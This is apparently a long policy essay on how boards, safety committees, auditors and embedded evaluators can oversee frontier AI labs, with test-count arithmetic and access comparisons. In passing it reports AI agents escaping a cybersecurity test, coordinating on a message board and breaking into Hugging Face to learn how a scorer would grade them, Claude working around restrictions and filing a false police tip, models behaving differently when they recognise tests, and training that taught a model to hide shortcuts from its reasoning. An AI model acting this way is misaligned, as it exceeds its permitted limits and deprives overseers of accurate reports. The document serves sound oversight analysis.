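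Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident. METR found no case of the model lying but could not rule this out.

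A board committee's right to see everything can therefore be of little use unless someone identifies the forty messages that matter. The committee then relies on a summary, and whoever writes it, human or machine, has much of the influence that management had before.

The investigation also covered only the period OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded what staff saw in May. It did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation. The investigators could explain in detail why the agents attacked Hugging Face (mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work), but not why the people in charge in July had not heard about a sighting in May.

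### When the Safety and Security Committee found out

The earliest firmly dated public reference to the SSC's oversight of the investigation is an OpenAI statement of 24 July, quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure post (2026) is dated 21 July and has a similar sentence, but OpenAI has since updated the post and may have added the sentence later.

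The technical report says that teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response, and that the investigation and repairs went through OpenAI's "established safety governance processes". It describes the SSC's general duties but gives no date on which anyone informed the committee. The accompanying blog post does not mention the committee.

So the SSC presumably knew by 24 July. Not For Private Gain points out that there is no public information on whether it knew anything before the attack. The incident-response leaders did not know about the message board, so the committee is unlikely to have heard about it from them. But they did know that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and someone could have told the committee that before evaluations resumed on 7 July. If nobody did, OpenAI's reporting rules were too weak or staff ignored them. Otherwise,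 the committee knew and let the tests go ahead, which would raise doubts about its judgement.

Members of Congress have asked for some of the missing facts. Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that OpenAI had not told him how often its internally deployed models had exceeded their authorized boundaries in the past year, or how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone. He gave the company until 15 September to reply. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is unverified whether OpenAI answered either man.

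Casar's two numbers would also help the SSC. If staff had counted 40 boundary violations and told the committee about three, members could ask why staff left out the other 37. If staff had no count, members would learn that their briefings depended on what people happened to remember.

### Anthropic and the false police tip

Anthropic had a smaller failure of the same kind. In July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

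Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had acted on real websites without anyone intending it. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

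Anthropic's directors and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have considerable power over the company's leaders, but those leaders had nothing to pass on until someone at Anthropic noticed the tip. That excuses only the delay before the tip was noticed, because once a company knows, it chooses whom to tell and when, and its board can set a deadline for doing so.

Anthropic deserves credit for looking for such cases and publishing them. A company that looks harder will report more incidents, so an overseer who holds every report against the company gives staff a reason to look less. When a company tests thousands of agents at a time, a long run of briefings with no incidents ought to worry a committee more than regular reports of small embarrassments.

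### Briefings, notice and automatic triggers

The simplest remedy is a fixed schedule of briefings. Directors then don't have to justify each request, and they can more easily notice when executives omit a subject, particularly if executives must answer the same questions each time. In July 2026, a useful question for OpenAI's executives would have been which tests the company continued after a security alert and who made that decision.

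Scheduled briefings can come too late, however. Two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the first break-in at Hugging Face, so the whole episode could easily have fallen between quarterly briefings. Briefings also depend on honest answers. Toner's board met Altman regularly, but by her account he still misinformed it.

A right to advance notice works better for decisions that management plans, such as a release or the transfer of a model to another company. Anthropic's trustees have such a right. Advance notice could also have covered the restart on 7 July, if OpenAI had required staff to inform the SSC before resuming any test they had stopped after a break-in. But someone has to recognize that the rule applies, and a restart after two days of repairs may look like routine maintenance to the people doing it.

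Unplanned events need a reporting trigger that depends as little as possible on anyone's judgment of what is important. In May, a rule to tell the committee within 48 hours if a model reaches the internet from a test that is supposed to block it would have applied at once. A rule to tell the committee about "serious misalignment" would not have helped, because the team that saw the message board evidently did not grasp what it meant.

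OpenAI is writing triggers for its own staff. They will cover unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve its restart. In its published outline, OpenAI doesn't specify when the SSC must hear about an incident.

OpenAI found that probing of forbidden areas became more common over one of its training runs, and a committee that received a message about every attempt would soon stop reading the messages. A workable rule might require executives to report only a few events immediately, such as any effect on another organization's systems, and to include the rest in a regular count with a few examples picked by someone outside management.

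### Observers and inspection rights

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can attend board meetings of the company's public benefit corporation as an observer, without a vote. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the company must also give him any additional information on safety and security that it shares with its directors, so executives can't tell the board about a danger without telling him too.

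OpenAI's two boards share most of their directors, so the larger information gap is between both boards and the people who run the tests. An observer seat does not narrow that gap, and it does not help if executives inform neither board.

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law also lets directors examine a corporation's books and records themselves, for a purpose reasonably related to their position as directors. If the company refuses, the director can go to court, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. Toner's request for the safety board's approvals shows that a director can learn a lot from one well-chosen document, even without suing.

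But she knew what to ask for, because Altman had made a specific claim she could check. No director could have asked for records of the message board in June 2026 without some hint that it existed. Litigation is also far too slow for a test that lasts a few days, and a director who sues the company can expect worse relations with everyone who prepares the board's papers.

The statutory right belongs to directors, so advisory panels and outside trustees need a contract to get anything similar. This is awkward for Kolter, who is only an observer at the company that owns most of the records he would want. The restructuring terms partly make up for this by giving the nonprofit access to the company's research, models and employees.

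### Private sessions and internal audit

Overseers who have access to employees can hold private sessions with them, without executives present. A committee could meet every month with the people who run evaluations and ask what had surprised them. In such a session, the team that spotted the message board in May might well have mentioned it as a curiosity, without first having to decide that it was serious enough to report. These sessions are easier on staff than making a formal complaint, because the committee calls the meeting and everyone in the job takes a turn attending.

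Sutskever's memo shows the weakness of relying on what people say in private. His evidence was partly second-hand, and he said later that such evidence should lead to further investigation. Members therefore need a way to check what they hear, preferably without revealing who told them. They also can't meet everyone, and if a manager chooses who attends, the sessions may turn into another briefing.

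An internal audit function would give the board its own staff to test whether the company's controls work. Internal auditors are employees, but they are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Large companies have long used them to check their accounts and legal compliance. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that AI developers should use them for safety too, because they could find weaknesses in risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

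The main advantage is that auditors don't have to wait for something to go wrong. In the spring of 2026, an auditor at OpenAI could have listed all the evaluations in progress and checked which had chain-of-thought monitoring. That would have exposed the gap at ExploitGym even if no one had heard of the message board. The auditor could also have set off a harmless test alert to see who heard about it and how long that took.

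Schuett acknowledges that audits create friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognize bad practices. The board can reduce the risk of capture by choosing the head of the audit function, setting their pay and deciding when to dismiss them. Skilled auditors are harder to find, because the people best able to judge whether a test environment is secure are often the ones a company wants to build it.

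Audits can also be too slow. A six-week audit describes the controls as they were when it started, but OpenAI rebuilt its package service in about a day, and the agents found a way around the new one within three days. Auditors would probably do better to check continuously that monitoring is running, and to save full reviews for things that change more slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a test.

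## Access to models, evaluations and documents

An auditor can confirm that monitoring software is running without knowing much about the model it monitors. To find out whether the model would misbehave or could evade the monitoring, an assessor has to study the model and the records of how the company trained and used it. AI companies now give outsiders some access to these, on terms that vary widely.

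### What each level of access can establish

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. One such claim might be that a new coding model never disables safety checks in the software it works on.

An assessor with black-box access can give the model coding tasks and read the code it returns. If the model disables a check, she has disproved the claim that it doesn't do so, but if it disables none, she has learned only about the tasks she tried. Outside testers have mostly worked this way, sometimes well before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as final launch candidates.

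*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on such tests. An auditor who can only send queries has to find harmful prompts largely by trial and error, and learns little about why the model failed. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards the failure. The paper also calls for auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Apollo Research cites it in arguing for embedded evaluators.

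A version of the model without safeguards helps the assessor distinguish what the model can do from what it will do. A refusal to help with a weapon doesn't show whether the model could help. In the case of the coding model, the company might filter out bad code before customers see it. With the filter off, the assessor can count how often the model tries to disable a check, and so judge how much the company's claim depends on the filter.

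The model's written reasoning can show why it took an action. If the model deletes a check after writing that the check would fail and that removing it would be quicker, the assessor knows that the deletion was deliberate.

With the weights and internal activity, she can retrain the model slightly to see how easily the behaviour comes out, or look for internal patterns that accompany it. Outsiders may also need the weights to repeat someone else's test, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, pointed out in remarks reported by EconoTimes. The weights are only part of the product, because an agent also depends on its harness, the software that lets the model use tools. Solaiman said a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

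Training data and logs help explain good results as well as bad ones. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. An assessor who can see which tasks the company trained on and what it rewarded has a much better chance of finding out.

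Internal documents and interviews are mostly evidence about the company. They can show, for example, whether anyone reviews a coding model's changes and what happened the last time it disabled a check, which testing the model would not reveal.

### What reviewers learned from private documents

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report concluding that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of its models inside the company. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report using non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to provide much evidence about overall risk. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence,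 including its own tests of the model.

According to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, METR reached a similar verdict on the part of Anthropic's August report about misaligned models. The private version contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested.

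The reviewers accepted that the overall risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. A board that read only the conclusion would miss the reason for the low risk. That reason is the most important part of the review because limited ability can't keep the risk low as models improve, though safeguards might.

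Sometimes the private version differs only slightly from the public one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a director deciding how urgently to act would want to know how close the estimate was to two.

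### How many tests are enough

Rare behaviour is hard to rule out by testing. Let *p* be the fraction of tasks in which the coding model disables a check. The chance that it behaves well in one task is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it behaves well in all of *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the assessor needs enough tasks to bring that second figure down to 0.05:

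*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If the model disables a check once in 1,000 tasks, she needs about 3,000 tasks. At once in 10,000 she needs about 30,000. (For rare behaviour, 3 divided by *p* is a good approximation.)

If a model disables a check in one of every 10,000 tasks, an assessor who runs 3,000 tasks has only a 26% chance of seeing it happen. But if staff and customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will disable a check about 100 times a day. An assessor who finds no cases in 3,000 tasks can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000, which may not be low enough. An oversight body that hears "we found no cases" should therefore ask how many tasks the assessor ran.

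The formula gives the minimum number of tasks. If the assessor overlooks half the cases in which the model disables a check, she needs twice as many. The tasks also have to resemble the model's real work, since she can learn little about how the model treats a bank's software from 30,000 variations on building a website. Agent tasks can also be long. If each takes an hour, 100 agents working at once need twelve and a half days without a break to complete 30,000 tasks.

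### Models that recognise a test

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is doubtful for recent models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI demonstrated how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

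Suppose the coding model disables a check in one of every 100 real tasks, but in only one of every 100,000 tasks it recognises as tests. The number of test tasks needed for a 95% chance of catching this behaviour then depends on how often the model recognises them.

| Share of test tasks the model recognises | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| None | About 300 |
| 90% | About 3,000 |
| 99% | About 27,000 |
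| All | About 300,000 |

The model is equally dangerous in all four rows, and the assessor usually can't tell which row she is in. If she runs 3,000 tasks and the model recognises all of them as tests, she has about a 3% chance of catching it. She would probably report a rate below one in 1,000, when the rate in real use is at least ten times as high. Running more tests of the same kind is an inefficient way to make up for this, and more realistic tests only work until the model learns to recognise them too.

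Deeper access gives assessors some ways to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. Assessors who can read a model's reasoning can look for remarks about being tested, although a model might recognise a test without writing that down. With white-box access, they can search for internal activity that accompanies this recognition and try to suppress it. They can also study records of the model's real work inside the company, which was not set up as a test. These records may not include rare situations, but they are probably the best single addition to ordinary tests.

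### When training changes what a model writes

Overseers who rely on a model's written reasoning need to know how the company trained the model to write it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

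The number of shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had trained the model to leave some shortcuts out of its reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the training was working. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

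The effect may differ in size in other models, since this was one accident in one run. Even the lower figure is a problem for overseers, because the reasoning was already an incomplete record before the accident. An assessor who wants to know how often the coding model disables checks has to inspect the code as well as the reasoning.

She also has to ask whether anything in training rewarded or penalised the reasoning. The company may give the wrong answer in good faith, because nobody plans a mistake like Google's, but training records would let her check. A committee that receives a reassuring figure based on written reasoning could at least ask whether the figure improved because the model changed its behaviour or because it stopped mentioning that behaviour.

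### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedding evaluators in a company is the main attempt to provide several of these levels of access at once. METR's six staff at Anthropic have nearly the same access as an employee. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to these evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The company withholds a few defined categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

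Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier get only what Anthropic thinks a narrow investigation requires. Anthropic's other partners are at an early stage and have less access than METR, but the company hopes to eventually have several evaluators in the top tier.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments were narrower than METR's at Anthropic, and the table compares them.

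| Assessor | Scope | What is open to them | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work in practice | Most internal tools, systems and information | The public and Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | The public, through two reports, and OpenAI |
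| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internal activity of models | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | The public and OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety case documents | The public, OpenAI and its Safety and Security Committee |

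The assignments also differ in length. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December, with a longer assessment planned for 2027. METR's arrangement with Anthropic appears to be open-ended. A six-week pilot belongs near the bottom of the four levels of assurance proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), which range from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should work even if a company tries to deceive its auditors.

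Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of this promise, and that Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. They can publish what they asked for and what OpenAI refused.

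Narrow assignments have advantages. Four teams with separate questions will probably investigate each one more thoroughly than one team trying to cover a whole company. Within its assigned training run, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more.

But a narrow assignment works badly when the problem is somewhere nobody thought to look. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a cybersecurity test, so an assessor assigned only to OpenAI's alignment evaluations might never have seen the records. Someone with employee-like access could have followed an odd alert from one system to the next without needing permission and found the agents' message board, though she might also have missed it.

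The OpenAI pilot may be better than Anthropic's arrangement in one respect: it gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) a source of information that management doesn't write. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also bring disputes about access directly to the committee if its contacts at OpenAI and the company's executives don't resolve them. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a similar route from METR to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, though nothing obvious would prevent one.

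### Security, trade secrets and cost

Companies have serious reasons to limit access. Model weights are valuable to thieves, and an outside evaluator may be easier to break into than the developer. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a large amount of its credits. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

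Companies usually address the risk of theft by bringing the assessors to the data. Anthropic provides METR's team with hardware and office space, and OpenAI is providing Transluce with devices and a temporary workspace. If the weights and documents stay on the company's machines, someone who breaks into the evaluator's network can steal much less. Casper and colleagues suggested physical safeguards of this kind in 2024, along with technical and legal ones.

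Because people can still leak what they have seen, Anthropic limits access to a small team under an enforceable contract, and OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The screening is reasonable, but it also gives OpenAI a say in who assesses it. Recording whom the company turned down and why would be worthwhile, because the SSC could then see whether the company kept rejecting the toughest candidates.

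Trade secrets are a more awkward problem because METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are competitors. Anthropic addresses this by separating the embedded team from everyone else at METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. It also says it withholds its models' architecture because a leak would be especially harmful and the information is usually of little relevance to risk.

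Assessors probably don't need architectural details most of the time, but some designs may make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor, as the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed warned the SSC in October. An assessor who can't see the architecture could find that the reasoning had become less informative without being able to say why. Anthropic allows staff to share architectural details, with explicit approval, when they are highly relevant, but this helps only if the assessor suspects that the design matters and asks about it.

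The need for secrecy also seems to be a stronger reason to limit what evaluators publish than what they see. METR saw the evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research that the company then redacted to avoid helping competitors. An oversight body inside the company could read the full version without competitors learning from it.

Cost is the most practical objection. Assessors use computing power that the company could otherwise sell or use for research, and Solaiman notes that testing complete agents remains expensive. They also take up the time of people who know the systems. When SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, Anthropic gave it an unedited copy and 110 pages of extra material, then answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, 春夏冬 reports. METR says it has used answers to more than two dozen questions from one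 of its earlier reviews.

These costs are small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, though safety staff may be scarcer than money. Companies can also reduce them by sharing records they already have. The coding assessor may not need to run 30,000 new tasks if the company can show her 30,000 finished ones. This is one reason Transluce's access to many past transcripts could be worth more than the same number of new tests. Who should pay the assessors is a separate problem.

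### What the European code requires

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does have rules on access for external evaluators more generally. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, those that the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

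Before releasing such a model, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to testing it themselves. A company can skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough and still couldn't find anyone qualified. The first exception could cover many modest upgrades, depending on how strictly regulators read it.

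After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. If these models write out their reasoning, the evaluators must be able to read it. Signatories can provide access through an online interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply.

For the coding model, an evaluator could therefore insist on seeing what it does with the filter off and what it writes while doing it. These provisions would not entitle her to its training records or to interviews with staff, and they cover only versions on the market, so they would not give her access to a model that only employees use. The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source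 code. But those experts work for the Commission, so a company's own trustees or safety committee would still have to negotiate access for any assessor they wanted to use.

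## Expertise, staff and money

Early in 2027, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should receive Transluce's unredacted findings on the company's alignment tests. If Transluce concludes that some tests don't measure what OpenAI thinks they do, the committee will have to decide whether that matters for the next release. It would need someone with technical skill and a few free days to work through the report, and it might need other staff and computing power to rerun the doubtful tests. If executives object that test design is outside the committee's remit, its members will want a lawyer who doesn't work for the company. They also need a budget that executives can't cut in response to unwelcome findings.

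### Who sits on the main bodies

The SSC gained a second AI researcher in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, joined Zico Kolter on the committee. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, Christiano joined only the nonprofit's board, so his appointment also met the requirement for a second nonprofit director who is not on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The SSC's other known members are a technology executive, a lawyer and a retired general.

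The LTBT has had no known alignment researcher since Christiano left in 2024. When Ben Bernanke became a trustee in 2026, the four trustees had experience in global health, national security, law, policy and economics, according to Anthropic. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, joined later that year. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of the head of a drug company and a former White House official. The drug company head should know a lot about testing potentially lethal products, but neither member is an AI researcher.

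| Body | Members' backgrounds | Time | Dedicated staff | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSC (OpenAI) | AI research (two members), technology business, law, military | Part-time, hours unverified | None publicly known | Unverified |
| LTBT (Anthropic) | Global health, national security, law, policy and economics, as of Bernanke's appointment | Unverified | Unverified | For time and service only, amount unverified |
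| Safety and risk committee (Anthropic) | Drug industry, business and government | Part-time, hours unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Oversight Board (Meta) | Mainly law, journalism, human rights and politics | Part-time | Yes, including a data team | Reportedly six figures |

The figures for Meta's board come from Schuett and colleagues and date from 2023 or earlier. The board, which judges social media posts and policies, is the only one of the four bodies with a staff that outsiders can see at work. The other three deal with risks that could kill many people, but the public can't tell how many hours a week their members spend on the job.

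### OpenAI's promise of staff and resources

Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI's nonprofit was employed to support oversight of the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered this charge directly. The closest thing to an answer came in May, when Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said the public benefit corporation (PBC) was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this leaves out the nonprofit's duty to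 oversee the company. Taylor was answering a question about researchers, so he may not have been thinking of the SSC, but a board chair who thought of oversight as one of the nonprofit's main jobs would probably have mentioned it.

The committee has a strong claim to more help. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the PBC must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably requires, free of charge, including the PBC's research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides. The PBC can't end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent.

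But the nonprofit's whole board, not the SSC, has the right to decide. If the SSC wanted twenty engineers and executives offered three, the committee would have five of the board's 11 votes, one short of a majority, assuming its four earlier members still serve. The other six directors all sit on the PBC's board too, and one of them, Sam Altman, runs the company that would lose the engineers.

The support agreement is not public, and Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with it. That rating seems fair, because OpenAI could have assigned people to the committee without announcing it. If so, the company could settle the matter by publishing a headcount.

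Employees borrowed from OpenAI would know its systems from their first day, but would later return to the managers whose decisions they had criticised. The nonprofit could avoid this by hiring its own people, and it can afford to. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Twenty specialists at $1 million each, including overheads, would cost $20 million, or 2% of that minimum.

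The committee may also need its own lawyers. For example, whether it can stop a training run depends on how one reads the memorandum and an unpublished contract, and the company's lawyers represent a client with an interest in the answer. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the nonprofit's board has separate counsel. Directors who sit on both boards get annual training on their duties to each, but under the memorandum, the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside counsel deliver it.

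### How much a committee has to read

Reading alone takes up a good deal of time. A system card is the report a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. OpenAI's are often shorter, but the SSC also needs to see internal reports. A rough estimate of one member's reading for a year might use these assumptions:

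- Each major release comes with a 120-page system card, at 500 words a page. That makes 60,000 words, or five hours at 200 words a minute.
- The internal reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards are together as long as the card, which adds another five hours.
- There are six major releases a year. OpenAI's in 2026 included at least GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, the last of which OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates to 5 November.
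- Staff also send a 40-page safety report every month, which takes 20 hours a year to read.

The total is 6 × 10 + 20 = 80 hours a year, or about an hour and a half a week. Tables of test results take longer to read than prose. At half the reading speed, the total would be 160 hours.

Whether that is manageable depends on how many hours members work. Schuett and colleagues describe commitments for ethics boards ranging from one or two hours a week to full-time. At two hours a week, a member has 104 hours a year, and reading at the faster speed would leave 24 of them for all meetings, interviews and follow-up questions. At 15 hours a week, reading would take about a tenth of the member's time. The work also comes in bursts. Ten hours of reading in the week before a launch is a lot for Kolter, who runs a university department.

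A careful reader can notice that a test is missing or that a conclusion doesn't follow, but not that a result is wrong. Checking results takes far more work. The six people from Apollo Research will spend their four months at OpenAI on a single subject. At 160 hours a month each, that is 3,840 hours. Five committee members working two hours a week would work 520 hours in a year, divided among all the subjects in their remit.

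The SSC therefore can't do much checking itself, even with excellent members. It has to choose a few important claims and have someone else test them. But extra staff can't make up for missing access. Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its pilot, which could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

### Who controls the budget

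The simplest way to fund an oversight body is for the company to pay its costs each year. Axon gave each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, or $15,000 for a year with two meetings, excluding travel. Staff from the Policing Project did research and drafted the board's reports. This arrangement is cheap, but a company that dislikes a report can spend less on the body the following year.

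Meta funded its Oversight Board several years in advance through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back if a ruling embarrasses it. The company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to the trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. Schuett and colleagues put the Board's budget at $20 million a year. At that rate, the first sum would have lasted six and a half years.

The protection weakens as the money runs out. Meta has promised to fund the Board through 2028 (the amount is unverified), and members who want it to continue after that have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Meta also appointed the trustees who manage the money. A trust that Meta had to top up whenever it held less than three years' costs would be safer, because the Board would never reach a final year of funding in which it had to bargain for more.

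Philanthropy can fund oversight without money from the company. METR has relied mainly on donations, including about $17 million raised in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which funds large charitable projects. But donors can lose interest, and some of the richest people who care about AI safety have invested in AI companies.

Evaluators can also charge fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organization generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. It won't accept payment that depends on the outcome, or separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid some private consultants but never made payment conditional on their findings.

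Such rules stop a company from buying a particular result, but an evaluator who needs next year's contract still has a reason to avoid displeasing the company. Evaluators who charge nothing must fund skilled staff some other way, and AI companies can offer those people very high salaries. Fees would be less of a worry if the oversight body chose and paid the evaluator. The OpenAI Foundation has enough money to do this for the SSC.

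### Who pays the embedded evaluators

Transluce has published the clearest financial terms. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo's usual policy suggests that it charges OpenAI for its work, but this is unverified for the pilot.

METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepted free model access and computing credits. It is unverified whether this also holds for its embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. Free credits are still a form of dependence, since METR could hardly have done its part of the Hugging Face investigation without those from OpenAI.

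It is also unverified whether OpenAI pays Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for a company to assess a potential buyer, and it would be useful to know when the talks ended. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments have a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which might cover cases like this.

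Overseers' other financial interests can matter more than their fees. Adam D'Angelo, an SSC member, runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he owns equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreement. There is no evidence that either interest has affected his decisions. But the memorandum bars SSC members from considering the financial interests of OpenAI's shareholders, and it is harder to trust that members will follow that rule if their own businesses gain from OpenAI's growth.

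### Specialists or generalists

A specialist on the committee can tell when a briefing leaves out important information. If management reports that a model passed its alignment tests, a specialist might ask how often the model recognised that it was being tested. A generalist could hire an expert to ask the same question, but would first have to suspect that the briefing was incomplete. Specialists may also get franker answers from engineers, who don't have to simplify for them.

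A specialist can also bring doubts about the company's plans. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three, though he calls these numbers subjective. He says the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make that risk acceptably low. People who think his numbers are far too high may see him as biased, but a committee whose members all found the company's plans reassuring would have little reason to examine those plans closely.

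The case for generalists is that many of the committee's decisions aren't technical. Deciding how much risk to accept for a useful product, or whether to believe an executive who has been wrong before, takes judgement that people can acquire running a hospital or a central bank. Ben Bernanke, for example, dealt with a financial crisis in which experts disagreed and time was short. Generalists are also less likely to have close friends and former colleagues at the companies they oversee. AI safety is a small field, and Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI.

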